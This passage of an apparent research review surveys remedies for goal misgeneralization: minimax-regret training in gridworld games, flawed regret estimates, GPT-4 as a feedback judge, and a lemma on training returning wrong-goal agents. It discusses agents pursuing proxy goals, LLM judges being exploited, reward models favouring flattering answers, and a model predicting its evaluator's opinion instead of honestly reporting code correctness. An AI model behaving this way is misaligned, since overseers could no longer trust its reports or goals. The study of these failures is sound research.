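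By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum earns a reward in deployment within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. A policy that can see the whole level can act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average over any mix of them.

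The two theorems use the same ε, but it is much harder to come within ε of the optimum in every level than on average. Average-reward training can also rule out the proxy if it is precise enough. Regret is never negative, so a policy within ε of the best average has an average regret of at most ε/α on the conflict levels. If α is 1%, training would have to come within 0.0002 of the best average to guarantee a regret of 0.02 there. Minimax regret gives rare levels full weight, so training with it doesn't need this precision.

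The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose a prize is in one of two identical boxes and the agent can open only one. Every policy then has a regret of at least 0.5 for one of the two arrangements. The worst case can't fall below that, so reducing a regret of 0.4 in a conflict level doesn't improve the minimax regret objective. The paper suggests a refined objective that also rewards lowering regret in the other levels.

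Maximizing the worst-case reward doesn't work as a substitute for minimizing the worst-case regret, because the adversary can choose levels in which no agent can earn any reward. When the researchers tried this in a maze game, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes. The agents did not learn to perform well even in the ordinary mazes.

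### The gridworld experiments

The researchers tested the theory in three games on a 13 × 13 grid, all of them adapted from games that Langosco's group used:

- In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the dish is the proxy. Touching either one ends the episode.
- In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and conflict levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

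The share of training levels in which the goals conflicted ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. After training, each agent played 256 levels in which the goals conflicted.

The ordinary method, *domain randomization*, draws fresh levels from the fixed training mix. The researchers compared it with two approximations to minimax regret. PLR⊥ keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains only on those. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited copies if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could produce varied copies of conflict levels but could not turn an ordinary level into a conflict level.

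With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until conflict levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that pursued the proxy still performed well in ordinary levels and reached the proxy in conflict levels, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the game.

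The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer conflict levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of training levels were conflict levels, and some learned it at lower shares. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact maximum reward for each level, it worked in all three games at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, a run of 200 million steps draws only about 16 conflict levels out of 1.6 million, so ACCEL must have generated many more from the few it found.

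Training longer with domain randomization was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were conflict levels, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of conflict levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run because they also had to play levels to estimate regret, but this was a much smaller increase than going from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps.

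None of the methods reliably found a minimax-regret policy. Each failed when the share of conflict levels fell below some threshold, except for ACCEL with exact maximum rewards, which failed only when there were no conflict levels. When the researchers tested 122 cheese positions in a single maze, even some successful agents failed to reach the cheese in a few of them. Each agent's results come from only one training run, so the positions where agents fail may differ between seeds.

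### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used an estimate of regret. Calculating regret exactly required checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each level, which is feasible only in a small game. The practical estimate replaces the maximum reward with the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level.

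In a level with only three chests, an agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance. The estimated maximum reward is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low as well. This left the adversary with no incentive to favor conflict levels, and ACCEL's edits probably made the problem worse by producing more of the levels the adversary favored instead. The estimate may thus miss the regret of an agent that has fully adopted a proxy, because the agent never earns the higher reward that was available.

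Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a better estimate. It assigns high regret to runs in which the agent does worse than its critic predicted during the run. They tested it in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route and the agent must first fetch a key. PLR performed extremely poorly with the older estimates, but with the new one it outperformed every other existing method. Their own method, which builds each maze while the agent explores it, did better still, by a wider margin in larger mazes, but took about four times as long to train.

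Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve harder mazes, not whether they pursued a wrong goal. Their regret estimate could help detect one, because a critic that has learned to predict reward in the corner will be wrong when the cheese is elsewhere, which should raise the estimate. But the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, because the level may be unsolvable. A maze in which the agent always goes to the corner and never reaches the cheese would also score zero.

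*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by their *learnability* instead of estimating regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, so it is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. If an agent always fails in conflict levels, their learnability is zero, so this method would pass over them too.

Even an exact regret value doesn't show whether an agent missed a benefit or caused harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that an agent can fall short of the optimum and still be beneficial. They propose comparing its performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. The distinction matters mainly when substantial regret remains after training.

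### A language model as the judge

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried an early alternative in which a language model looks for the proxy and supplies the corrective reward. They used the maze game with cheese in the top right corner and varied the size of the corner region where the cheese could appear during training.

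The researchers paused the agent's training after two thirds of its 75 million steps, gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the game and 300 of the agent's runs, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. The answers to 80% of the queries included the point that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then placed the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, recorded 158 runs and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of them. They trained a reward model on the preferences from these comparisons and used it as the reward for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes.

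The agent reached cheese in new positions more often than an ordinarily trained agent for seven region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, as one should expect. At that size, the cheese was always in the corner in the mazes where the agent resumed training, so the reward model could not penalize the agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

GPT-4 was better at judging paths through a maze than at finding them. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, and the path did reach it in half of them. But it solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which took three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory find this encouraging for supervising agents whose tasks the supervisor can't perform. However, random guessing would have been right half the time, so the judgments were far from reliable.

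The 80% figure also overstates how much GPT-4 contributed to finding the proxy. In the published example, GPT-4 listed eight possible problems, including irregular mazes and fake cheese, and the researchers acted only on the one they already knew about. The comparison seems to use only one agent of each kind for each region size, which is weak evidence because agents trained with different seeds can behave very differently in these games.

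Researchers have since used language models to judge agents on many other tasks, and the judges have turned out to be exploitable. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a judge with 235 billion parameters gave high scores to a 7-billion-parameter model's predictions even when they showed no real understanding of the environment. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), describes judges that gather evidence by probing the live environment, and a reward model that trains on the agent's current behavior to keep up with it. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable while an agent keeps optimizing against it is an open problem. A flawed judge can also introduce new proxies, as reward models do when they give higher scores to confident or flattering answers.

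### When no training situation separates the goals

All of these methods need some situations in which the goals conflict. The impossibility lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers the case where there are none. Suppose the intended goal and another goal have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge sharply elsewhere. Then a procedure that can return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal.

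The lemma is compatible with Theorem 2, which covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If none of those levels contains a conflict, the proxy policy has zero regret in all of them. In the gridworld experiments, when training included no conflict levels and edits couldn't create any, the regret-based methods had no conflict levels to amplify. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL could learn the intended goal even though the original training mix had no conflict levels.

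The paper applies the lemma to honest answers. Suppose an engineer trains a model to say whether computer code is correct, and all of the engineer's labels are right. Then the goals "report whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals diverge on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If training does not favor one capable agent over another, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's opinion.

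Adding harder examples helps only if their labels are right. The paper also proves that, under some technical conditions, every fully capable agent will reproduce any predictable mistakes the evaluator makes during training. This is a particular danger for minimax regret. If the reward in a rare level mistakenly favors the proxy, an agent that pursues the intended goal has high regret there. The adversary would then select that level and train the agent toward the mistake.

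### Training does not return just any agent

The lemma's premise is that training is *indifferent* between agents that fit. The paper defines this to mean that, as far as the developers know, the algorithm may return either agent. A developer who knew that training would never return the unintended agent could reject the premise. But making that outcome unlikely doesn't refute the lemma, which only rules out being certain of avoiding it.

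Training strongly favors some cues over others, and Cheese on a Dish shows how easily a designer can change which ones. The agent's input is a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese. In the main experiments, the researchers used six identical grids to mark the dish, to make the proxy more attractive. With only one dish grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust when a small share of the levels were conflict levels. Additional dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce the wrong goal, although they added no information. They affected the regret-based methods much less.

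A designer could use the same effect in the opposite direction by making the intended cue easier to learn, as Hermann's group did by enlarging the birds in their photographs. Changing the loss, as in spectral decoupling, can also alter which cue the model relies on. These methods can work without conflict examples, but the designer has to know which cue is intended and whether a change favors it. Muon, for instance, helped or hurt depending on whether the intended cue was the stronger one.

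A training bias toward the proxy can also make the problem worse than if both goals were equally likely to be learned. When nearly every seed learns the proxy, as seems to happen in CoinRun, comparing runs reveals little. A designer who knew about this bias in advance would expect the failure, but that knowledge wouldn't prevent it.

The lemma also assumes that training selects agents by their behavior in the training situations. Inspecting how policies work could distinguish those that act alike for different reasons. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, for example, tests with the goal or lava in new places confirmed what inspecting an agent's decision tree had shown. But the agent got stuck in those tests, so it may have lacked capability rather than pursued a wrong goal.

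### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in what a designer must already be able to do. The table includes the diversification methods, which train models to disagree on unlabeled inputs.

| Remedy | What the designer must generate | What the designer must recognize or supply |
|---|---|---|
| Adding conflict levels by hand | Levels in which a known proxy fails | The proxy, and the correct reward in those levels |
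| Minimax regret | A range of levels that includes conflicts | The correct reward in rare levels, and a good estimate of the best achievable reward |
| Language-model feedback | New situations in which to observe the agent, and training situations where the correction matters | Which of the model's suggestions and judgments are right |
| Diversification | Unlabeled inputs that include conflicts | The intended answer to some of them, or the intended cue |
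| Making the intended cue easier to learn | A suitable change to the input, network or training method | The intended cue, and the effect of the change |
| Inspecting the policy | A policy that people or tools can interpret | A rule that relies on the wrong cue |

Minimax regret requires the least knowledge of the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* argues that the approach should also improve as AI systems become more capable, because they will be better at finding or constructing high-regret levels. That is plausible for games and simulators, where a program can compute the reward in any level. But for tasks that people have to judge, a better adversary would produce more of the unusual cases that people judge least reliably.
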